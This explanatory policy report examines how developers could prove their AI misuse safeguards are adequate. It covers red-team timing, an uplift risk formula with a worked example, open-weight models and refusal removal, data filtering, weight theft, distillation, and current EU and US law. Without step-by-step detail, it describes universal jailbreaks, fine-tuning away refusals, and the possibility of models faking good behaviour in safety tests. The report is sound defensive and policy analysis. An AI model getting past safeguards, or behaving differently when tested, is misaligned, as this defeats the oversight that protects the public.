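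Evidence from real attackers is scarce, and most of it comes from the companies. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined his examples and replied that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and the rest was general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Such a review can miss the most successful attackers, because their requests looked harmless.

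The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 fits both views. The safeguards did not stop Claude from helping the attackers, who broke into some of the networks they targeted. But because the attackers had to work through Anthropic's servers, the company could reconstruct what they did and attribute the campaign to a state.

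## How could a developer prove that its safeguards are enough?

Red teams usually report how many hours they needed to break a safeguard. To claim that its safeguards are adequate, a developer also has to estimate how many people will try to cause harm, how long they will persist, how much the model would help them and how much damage they could do.

### AISI's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives developers a procedure for collecting the evidence, along with a template of questions to answer. Applied to the hypothetical model Heron, it has five steps:

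1. State the requirement, including the attackers and the assumptions, as Heron's developer did in its claim about a science graduate.
2. Describe the safeguards. The developer lists its system, access and maintenance safeguards. Protection against theft of the model belongs in a separate document.
3. Document the evidence. This can include red-team results, scores on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders gather or assess some of it.
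4. Plan regular reassessment after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The AI Security Institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

The procedure has no pass mark, so two companies could follow every step, collect identical evidence and reach opposite verdicts. The AI Security Institute later described two missing pieces, a way to measure how well safeguards work and thresholds on that measure for a given level of risk.

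### The misuse safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a developer could argue that its safeguards are enough. Three of the six authors worked at AISI. In its example, the model can already give dangerous help when unprotected, so the developer can't argue that it is too weak to matter. The developer must argue that, with safeguards, the model does not raise a certain kind of risk above a threshold T, which could be a number of expected deaths a year or an amount of financial damage.

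Three narrower claims support this one:

- The model could push the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to causing harm.
- The novices' use of the model will not push the risk above T as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is in use.

In this argument, a novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person works on it for more than two weeks.

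Breaking the argument up this way makes it easier to challenge, because the top claim loses its support if any of the three fails. For example, Anthropic could not easily have claimed that Claude Mythos 5 was dangerous only when novices used it, because it acknowledged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer in that position would need a second safety case for those attackers.

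Most of the evidence concerns the claim about novices. The developer has to show that its tests do not underestimate the current risk. It also has to estimate how far the risk could rise over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and show that it could repair them or restrict access within that month.

### Timing the red team

First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of a real attack. The staff who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. One tester's curve might show five requests after 20 hours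 and eight after 60. If the tester then found a universal jailbreak, the curve would rise steeply, because the remaining requests would take almost no extra time.

The developer needs to test account bans separately, because a team that kept losing its accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them keep their accounts. It then adds the time a real user would need to get back in to the testers' hours. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

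The imagined developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester could use a new jailbreak on the whole set of requests in one afternoon, but a novice who can use only about three answers a day might find that it no longer works the next morning. In the test, the developer therefore retrains the safeguards after every three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

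Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be at least as capable as the novices they stand in for. The developer hires contractors with proven skill, pays them a bonus for getting past the safeguards, replaces those who do much worse than the rest, and makes sure none own shares in the company. The testers may use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and may attempt the requests in any order. They can also resubmit answers, up to once every five minutes, until the grader accepts one. A novice has no grader and may waste weeks on a wrong answer, so allowing resubmission should make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

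The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T. The red team keeps working after release and also looks for jailbreaks that other people have posted or are selling. If the tests predict that the risk will go above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

### From hours to harm

Clymer and colleagues convert the red team's hours into an estimate of harm with what they call an uplift model, which is a formula rather than an AI system:

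R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected damage per year, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. p(t) is the chance that an attacker who works for time t succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of attackers by how long they persist, from those who soon give up to those who continue for years. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and again with no model, then subtracts the second figure from the first to get the uplift.

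Safeguards enter the formula as lost time. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers from Heron and would work through them in six months if Heron had no safeguards. If getting past the safeguards for all 60 takes another six months, then a year's work with the safeguarded Heron gives the same chance of success as six months with the unprotected one. In symbols:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

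Here r is the number of answers, Q is how many of them a novice uses per month, and E(r) is the total time spent getting past the safeguards to obtain r answers.

The evasion times that AISI has measured would therefore cause a long delay only if the attacker had to keep finding new jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and then keeps working adds only seven hours to a six-month project. If repairs forced the attacker to spend seven hours finding a new jailbreak for each day's work on the project, it would take nearly twice as long. If an expert can break a developer's safeguards in a day, most of the delay has to come from bans and fast repairs.

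### A worked example

Suppose experts expect ten attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, and 1,000 deaths from each success. Most attackers give up after a month, but a few persist for two years. Heron's safeguards double the time attackers need to make any given amount of progress. All the figures are invented.

| Attackers persist for | Share of attackers | Success with no model | Success with unprotected Heron | Success with safeguarded Heron |
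|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 6 months | 25% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 24 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Expected deaths a year (R) | | 7.5 | 57 | 28.5 |

With no model, the average chance of success is 25% of 0.1% plus 5% of 1%, or 0.075%. Multiplying by ten attempts and 1,000 deaths gives 7.5 expected deaths a year. The same calculation gives 57 for the unprotected Heron and 28.5 for the safeguarded one. Subtracting the 7.5 that would be expected anyway, the uplift is 49.5 without safeguards and 21 with them. (The paper's printed formula for the no-model case contains the unprotected model's curve, evidently by mistake. It would give the safeguarded Heron an uplift of minus 28.5, as if releasing it saved lives.)

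Expected deaths are an average over many possible years. The safeguarded Heron adds about a 2% chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, or about 20 expected deaths per year, although in nearly every year nobody would die. Heron passes if the limit is 25. The safeguards remove more than half of the uplift, but the 5% of attackers who persist for two years account for over a third of what remains.

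### When a jailbreak spreads

If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and Heron's developer can't fix it, the uplift rises back to 49.5, almost twice the limit. The rise is gradual because people who have just gained full access still have to do the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by making the safeguards fail completely at a chosen moment and recording how the rate of successful attacks changed. With their example figures, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, so a developer that needed one month for repairs would be in time. They call the one-month period arbitrary and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days.

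One month would also be too slow for Heron. If the chances of success rise evenly between the figures in the example, the uplift passes 25 about 20 days after the jailbreak appears and reaches about 27 after a month. By then, attackers who work for only a month get the full benefit, and those on longer projects get some of it. The extra expected harm in those last ten days is small, but the developer had promised to stay below the limit. The developer could keep that promise by repairing its safeguards faster, or by making them strong enough that the uplift starts well below 25.

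### Guessed inputs

Testers can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but not how many people will attempt a rare kind of attack or how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues would estimate these figures by surveying experts, and they call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters." Whether Heron passes depends on these estimates. It fails if there are 12 attempts a year instead of ten, which raises the uplift to 25.2, and no expert could tell those two rates apart for an attack that hardly anyone has ever tried. It also fails, with an uplift of about 28, if 10% of attackers rather than 5% persist for two years and correspondingly fewer give up after a month.

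An attack's chance of success is also hard to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats a biological attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed. Even extensive help with finding information may then make little difference if a physical stage remains nearly impossible. But an attacker can complete some stages in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent methods, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance of completing the stage is 36%. A calculation that includes only one method would make the attack look much harder than it is.

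Researchers have tried to make the guessing more systematic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) broke cyber risk down into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and the damage they do. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI adds, and one expert reviewed each estimate of the risk without AI. Language models produced further estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to sample repeatedly from the values that experts consider possible, which gives a range of results instead of a single number. A regulator could then require most of that range to lie below the limit. The range would still be too narrow if the experts all shared a mistaken assumption.

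Some of the uncertainty comes from the formula itself, which assumes that the number of attempts and the attackers' persistence are the same with or without the model. A helpful model might encourage more people to try and fewer to give up. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative by deliberately erring towards overstating the risk. They also warn against overstating it too much, because tests that keep "crying wolf" would burden companies for no benefit. Tightening safeguards in response to a false alarm would also burden honest users.

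Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain estimate is generally more useful than none, and one good reason to agree is that other people can challenge it. If Heron's developer publishes its estimate of ten attempts a year, a critic can replace the ten with 12 and show that the verdict changes, which would be impossible if the developer said only that the risk is low. The estimate deserves more trust when the result is far from the limit of 25. An uplift of 2 would stay below the limit even if the true number of attempts were ten times the experts' guess, but an uplift of 21 is too close to it to be conclusive.

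### Attacks that need little help

The argument works best for harms that require many answers over weeks or months. Much of cybersecurity doesn't fit, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards once may obtain a working exploit and use it long before a one-month repair period ends. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough for such threats, and they leave the problem unsolved.

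Cyberattacks also take so many forms that no set of test requests could cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing harmful tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If red-teamers can't get help with those, they probably can't get it with anything worse. But a developer might pass such a test by blocking much legitimate work too.

When the safeguards can't act in time, the safety case has to rely more on defences outside the company. In the formula, these can reduce either the damage per success or the chance of success. If better preparation halved the deaths from each attack in the Heron example, the uplift would fall from 21 to 10.5. The developer would need evidence that hospitals or network owners had made those preparations, and it can't control whether they maintain them.

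### Do red teams resemble attackers?

Clymer and colleagues require the average red-teamer to be more competent than the average novice. That is a reasonable way to estimate how long one person would take to get past the safeguards, but a released model has many users. If one user in 1,000 could find a universal jailbreak quickly, a red team of 20 ordinary users would have about a 2% chance of including one, while a service with 100,000 users would have about 100 of them. A team of specialists would do better, but it could still miss what somebody in a large crowd will find. Continuous testing can find methods that people share or sell, but it won't reveal a method that a small group keeps to itself.

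Existing tests don't measure time carefully enough for this argument. In Anthropic's tests of its newer classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used the time that red-teamers reported spending on each attack. People who work on and off for weeks may misremember this, and any error would make the estimate of harm wrong too. The developer also has to choose what counts as a successful answer. Cunningham and colleagues counted any answer that scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. If they had required 90%, the same safeguards would have seemed harder to beat, even though an answer 60% as good might be all an attacker needs.

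The argument also depends on the AI model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Clymer and colleagues considered this likely for the models of early 2025, partly because those models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer would have to check this again for each new model.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Even with perfect measurements, a regulator would still have to decide what T should be. The limit of 25 in the Heron example is invented, and no official figure exists to replace it. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction had held a public process to decide what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI, and neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can make that decision. A widely used aviation standard limits the chance of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems to one in a billion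 per flight hour. Experts agreed on that figure, but many uses of AI have no accident record to base such a figure on.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that AI companies' existing risk thresholds are largely qualitative or based on what a model can do. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, for example, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without quantifying that harm. The public has had little part in choosing these thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, gave one developer zero for how it set its risk tolerance, because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what they would accept.

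When the limit is set also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risks. A developer that first calculates an uplift of 21 and then proposes a limit of 25 has not really tested its safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues tried to work out a common limit for all companies. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it. They used $1 billion as a reference point because that is the damage that counts as a catastrophe under state laws in California and New York. To keep the added damage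 below that amount, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public.

Their result for public access stays above $1 billion across the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime. But the comparison with California's $1 billion is weaker than it looks, as they partly acknowledge. California's figure refers to a single incident, while their $68 billion is a yearly total, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from common crimes such as phishing and ordinary malware. A very large number of small frauds is a serious problem, but not the catastrophe that the law describes. They also left out what defenders would gain from the same model, and they guessed how much each form of restricted access reduces the risk. They gave no number for biology because they considered the evidence too thin.

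They therefore base their proposed rule for cyber on something testers can observe. A developer would need stronger safeguards once its model could complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. An outside tester could check this today. A regulator would then know when stronger safeguards are due, but not whether the safeguards the developer installs are enough.

A limit on uplift also needs an agreed baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) use conventional tools as the baseline, but the marginal-risk definition also allows developers to include rival AI models. Eight companies with models identical to Heron could then each report zero uplift, even though attackers would be expected to cause 21 more deaths a year than if none of the models existed.

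*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* outlines "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of test result instead of relying on a single number, and would indicate which attackers a set of safeguards is adequate against. Developers would report on each major way they offer a model, so Heron's public version and its version for vetted laboratories would get separate ratings. Levels would be easier to audit than an estimate of expected deaths, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable when choosing the level a given danger requires.

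### Criticism from safety engineers

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and military equipment use them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have adopted the name but little of the method. Engineers start a safety case when development starts and revise it until the system goes out of use. Most AI safety cases are instead written about a finished model, to argue that it is safe to release. The paper compares this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. For CBRN risks, a full safety case would include earlier choices, such as which scientific material to leave out of the training data.

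The survey behind this criticism includes the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, but the criticism only partly applies to it. The developer in their safety case keeps testing after release and has a deadline for repairs. But the safety case largely omits the earlier stages. Clymer and colleagues discuss removing dangerous knowledge from a model only in an appendix, as an alternative kind of safeguard. A developer that chose not to leave a dangerous set of documents out of the training data, even though it easily could have, would still pass as long as its safeguards kept the uplift below T.

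Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made. The uplift formula is vulnerable to this because the company that chooses the inputs also wants to release the model. If 12 attempts a year gives 25.2, the company may find reasons to use 11 instead. Somebody outside the company would have to question the inputs as well as check the arithmetic. AI safety cases have also had little outside scrutiny. None of those in the survey had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast.

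British safety regulation offers a partial solution to the lack of a set limit. It requires whoever is responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the burden of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose another classifier would cut Heron's uplift from 21 to 12 expected deaths a year and cost $1 million a year, with hardly any extra refusals. Under a fixed limit of 25, the developer could leave it out. Under the British principle, the developer would have to install it whether the limit was 25, 50 or not set at all. The principle is harder to apply when the main drawback of a safeguard is that it refuses requests from vaccine researchers, because the developer then has to weigh delayed medical work against a small chance of a catastrophe. The principle also gives no reason to withhold a model whose risk remains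 very high after every reasonably practicable safeguard, so a regulator that wanted to keep such a model off the market would still need a limit.

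## Can the requirement cover open-weight, stolen and foreign models?

The misuse safety case assumes that the developer can ban users, retrain its safeguards and restrict access within a month. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do none of this. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the best of these models are only months behind the leading closed ones. A rule that covers only hosted models from domestic companies therefore delays dangerous help instead of preventing it.

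### What a download leaves behind

Suppose Heron's developer publishes the weights, and the man who wanted help growing a virus runs Heron on his own machine. No classifier screens his questions unless he installs one, and the developer has no account to ban. If the developer later fixes a weakness, the man's copy stays the same. His copy includes Heron's trained refusals because they are part of the model, but he can remove them with further training or download a copy from which someone else has already removed them.

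By 2023, anyone could download Llama 2 Uncensored, a version of a Meta model without its safety features, for free from Hugging Face. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023) reports that one of his students at Berkeley got it running on a laptop in 15 minutes. It answered questions about bombs and mass killing, though not always coherently. The answers may have been useless, but the student didn't need to know how to defeat safeguards to get them.

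In 2025, AISI's experts took about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and about five hours for a well-defended closed one. Less well-defended closed models took about as little time as the open one, so closed weights alone give little protection. But a developer can repair a weakness in a closed model once it is found, while a weakness in an open-weight model remains in every downloaded copy.

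In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, and less often than other Chinese ones. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused no offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The results may differ because SaferAI's tasks made the user's purpose less obvious. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact, so an attacker who removed them could get more help than CAISI did.

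### What a few months are worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other estimates range from three to ten months:

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag |
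|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The overall figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. This may be because, as the UK AI Security Institute has suggested, developers trailing the leaders tune their models more heavily to well-known tests. The LessWrong analysis also warns that private tests could overstate the gap, because private testers often use outside hosting companies that may run open models badly.

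If a rule binds only closed models, each safeguard matters only until an equally capable open model appears. In the Heron example, safeguards cut the uplift from 49.5 to 21 expected deaths a year, a reduction of 28.5. If every attacker switches to the open model as soon as it appears, the safeguards prevent about 9.5 expected deaths in total with a four-month lag, or about 17 with a seven-month lag. These figures overstate the benefit for long projects, since an attacker who needs two years can start with the protected Heron and finish with the open model.

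The delay recurs with each new level of ability, so the rule would keep the newest abilities away from most attackers for a few months at a time. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute calls those months a short window in which network owners can prepare. It also cautions that the recent lag does not predict whether open models will match the jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

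A few months can be enough to find and patch many software flaws, especially if vetted defenders get the closed model first. But attackers can use a published fix to exploit the flaw before users receive the patch. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A few months help much less with biology, because RAND expects some of the defences it recommends to take years to build. A rule for closed models alone is therefore a reasonable stopgap against cyberattacks but a weak one against engineered epidemics.

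Price won't deter attackers for long. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated 32-step attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models, compared with $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5. The largest open models need data-centre chips, so most attackers would have to rent computing from a company that could refuse them. That obstacle is also temporary, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models from a year or less before.

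### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer that wants to publish weights safely has to make the model itself less dangerous. One way is to remove dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, is the most thorough public test of this method.

The researchers first made a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on biology that could bear on weapons, which they used as a fairly harmless stand-in for actual weapons information. A simple program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the keywords. In the strict version, they removed every document it found, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained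 models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without filtering.

Researchers attacked the filtered models by training them further on about 300 million tokens of the biology missing from their original training data, in up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the parameters slightly. The models still resisted learning it. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

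The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so running 10,000 steps is not a great obstacle in itself. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think attackers would have more trouble finding good training material. The stand-in documents and their test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to assemble. Most lone amateurs could not afford this work, though a state could.

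These results are limited evidence about a model like Heron, because the test models were small, had no training as chatbots, and answered factual questions instead of guiding anyone through a project. A user can also supply the missing documents. The researchers reply that if an attacker can easily find them, the model probably adds little, because the attacker could read them without it. That is only partly reassuring, since a novice may need help understanding them.

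Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Offensive cyber skill is hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Removing everything useful to an attacker might leave a model that few programmers would want.

### Training that resists tampering

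Developers can also try to suppress knowledge after the model has learned it. One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous text but not harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering against people who could only question the model, but it failed quickly once the researchers trained the model further, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records might remove the safeguard without meaning to.

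One explanation is that later training hides knowledge without erasing it. The UK AI Security Institute says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that people can undo current methods of this kind in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

Circuit breaking complemented filtering because it made the models worse at using dangerous documents that a user supplied. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this failed and often raised the models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge.

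These results mean that the developer of an open-weight model would have to show what the model can do after an attacker removes its refusals. Red-team hours spent on the refusals are nearly irrelevant. AISI therefore recommends audits before release in which testers get the weights and try to restore dangerous abilities. Heron's developer might give a team $250,000 and three months to do so, then test whether the altered Heron crosses the threshold. Such an audit can miss a method that somebody invents the following year, and the developer would have no way to respond. An open-weight model should therefore have to pass with a wider margin than a hosted one.

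### Theft and copying

Someone who steals Heron's weights gets the same freedom as someone who downloads them. The stolen model may be more dangerous than one meant for publication, because a developer that relies on classifiers has less reason to filter its training data. The theft doesn't have to be sophisticated, since LLaMA's weights leaked within a week of Meta sharing them with approved researchers.

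A developer can make theft slower and easier to notice. If Heron has a trillion parameters and each takes one byte, the file is a terabyte. A thief could send it out in about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, but would need about three months if the developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines that store it at one megabit per second. The cap would do little to stop an employee with physical access to the machines, so the developer also has to control who can reach them.

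A regulator would need evidence of these protections too, since every estimate in Heron's safety case assumes the weights are not stolen. The harm from a theft also depends on the thief. A state that kept the weights to itself would gain a useful tool, but misuse safeguards offer little protection against states anyway. If a thief published the weights, any amateur could use them.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Heron's classifiers would keep the most dangerous answers out of the training data. But the copy could still pick up Heron's general skill at reasoning and troubleshooting, learn its biology from published papers, and answer dangerous requests without refusing.

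Classifiers that look for weapons questions won't notice distillation, in which a copier trains a model on another model's answers, because nearly all of the copier's questions are harmless. The developer has to look for unusual volumes and patterns across accounts, and a patient copier can spread the questions over many accounts. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether Chinese and open-model companies could keep up with the leaders through distillation and hiring. If distillation helps them much, a developer that fails to detect it shortens their lag behind the leaders, which is what makes its safeguards useful.

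### Developers abroad

Many of the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A national regulator can set conditions for any company that sells in its market, wherever it is based. It has much less power over a company that posts model weights online for free and has no office, staff or customers in the country. The Model Safety Office could fine such a company but might be unable to collect the money.

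The Office does have power over domestic businesses that distribute or run foreign models, and could require a download site to remove a model above the threshold. Harris gives the example of GPT-4chan, a model trained to imitate hate speech. Hugging Face took it down only after more than 1,500 downloads, and it remained available elsewhere. AISI still thinks that stopping downloads can slow the spread of a dangerous model.

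The Office could also hold cloud companies responsible for the foreign models they offer. The companies could add their own classifiers and account checks. Honest customers could then keep using GLM-5.2, but attackers would face some of the obstacles that Heron presents. Attackers with enough hardware to run the model themselves would avoid these checks, and more people will have enough hardware as smaller models catch up with larger ones.

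Stricter safeguards at home could push some people towards foreign models. A biologist whom Heron keeps refusing may switch, and so may an attacker. Heron's developer would then no longer see the attacker's requests. But the attacker would be using a model several months behind, which helps defenders as long as the lag lasts. For more protection than that, governments would have to agree on safeguards with each other. They have some reason to, since an engineered epidemic could spread back to the country whose company published the model.

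### Whether to publish weights that nobody can protect

Harris, a former Meta employee, opposes any exemption for open-weight models. He would let developers publish a model if they can demonstrate that nobody can repurpose it to cause harm. His standard is that removing the model's safety features should not be significantly easier or cheaper than training a similar model from scratch. No current method comes close to meeting that standard for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so the standard would amount to a ban on publishing such models if they have dangerous abilities.

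Opponents of such a ban argue that it would sacrifice a lot. AISI, which also warns about the risks of open models, lists many of their benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, and a company can build on a model that the provider can't change or withdraw. Some safety research, including the experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, requires access to the weights. Security staff can use an open model to test their own networks when closed models refuse to help.

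The requirement could also reduce competition. If only companies with classifiers and round-the-clock monitoring may offer capable models, a few of them will decide who gets access and on what terms. Defenders of open release can point out that there is little evidence of added harm. In the Boston trial, even models without safety classifiers gave novices no significant advantage in the core tasks.

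Exempting models that lack dangerous abilities would answer much of this criticism. The duty would apply to any model above an ability threshold, however open it is, and developers could freely publish anything below it. Harris also favours tiers, but the criteria he suggested in 2023 would cover any model with more than 10 billion parameters or a training cost above $100,000. That would include Google's open Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, whether or not it could help anyone build a weapon. Testing for abilities is harder than counting parameters, but it would exempt most of the models that hospitals, students and small companies use.

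For models above the threshold, the thin evidence of harm is a stronger reason to wait than to publish, because a company can't tighten the safeguards on published weights if a later trial shows large uplift. Defenders of open release have a better argument when an equally capable open model already exists. A rival's hosted model can be withdrawn, but an open one can't, so attackers will still have it. If GLM-5.2 is already on thousands of machines, publishing another model with the same abilities adds little danger. A regulator could count only open models in the marginal-risk baseline, but a single careless release abroad would then relax the rule for everyone.

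Staged release is a compromise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which a developer opens a model further as it demonstrates safety. Heron's developer might host the model for six months, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them later if audits go well. Researchers would get access sooner than under a ban, and network owners would have time to patch their systems. But weights given to researchers can leak, as LLaMA's did, and a hosted trial reveals little about what people would do with an unprotected copy. Waiting also helps only if defenses improve in the meantime. Six months of patching may make a cyber-capable model much safer to publish, but a model that can help someone start an epidemic will be about as dangerous after six months as it was before.

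## What do laws now in force require?

European and American laws on catastrophic AI risk make no general exception for open-weight models. Whether they cover a developer depends on the computing power used in training and, in the American states, on revenue, so a developer can have duties before any test has shown that its model is dangerous.

The European Union's AI Act requires these developers to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse, while the laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require them to publish what they do about it.

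| Text | Who is covered | Misuse that counts | What the developer must do | Must safeguards be adequate? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Systemic risks, which under the Code of Practice include CBRN and cyber offence | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | Yes, but signatories of the Code set their own criteria for acceptable risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
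| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Expert-level CBRN help, and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | The same, with a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles risks | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
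| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Nearly as in California | Publish a framework and risk summaries, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Organisations that assess or audit AI | No list for developers | Nothing, as SB 813's assessments are voluntary | No | None for a developer that stays out |
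| White House Accord (September 2026, voluntary) | Six companies that signed | "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" | "Implement robust internal controls" and work with an outside auditor | No stated standard | None |

### Europe's duty to mitigate

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. California's threshold is ten times higher (DLA Piper, 2025). If Heron's developer used 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have duties in Europe but none under the three state laws.

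The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and mitigate the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the AI Act, an honest report that a red team broke Heron's safeguards in an afternoon would be evidence that the developer had not done enough. But the Act does not specify how low the risk must be.

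The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Companies can sign it to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't must show the European Commission by other adequate means that they comply. Meta declined to sign when the Code appeared. The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to analyse the risks of CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

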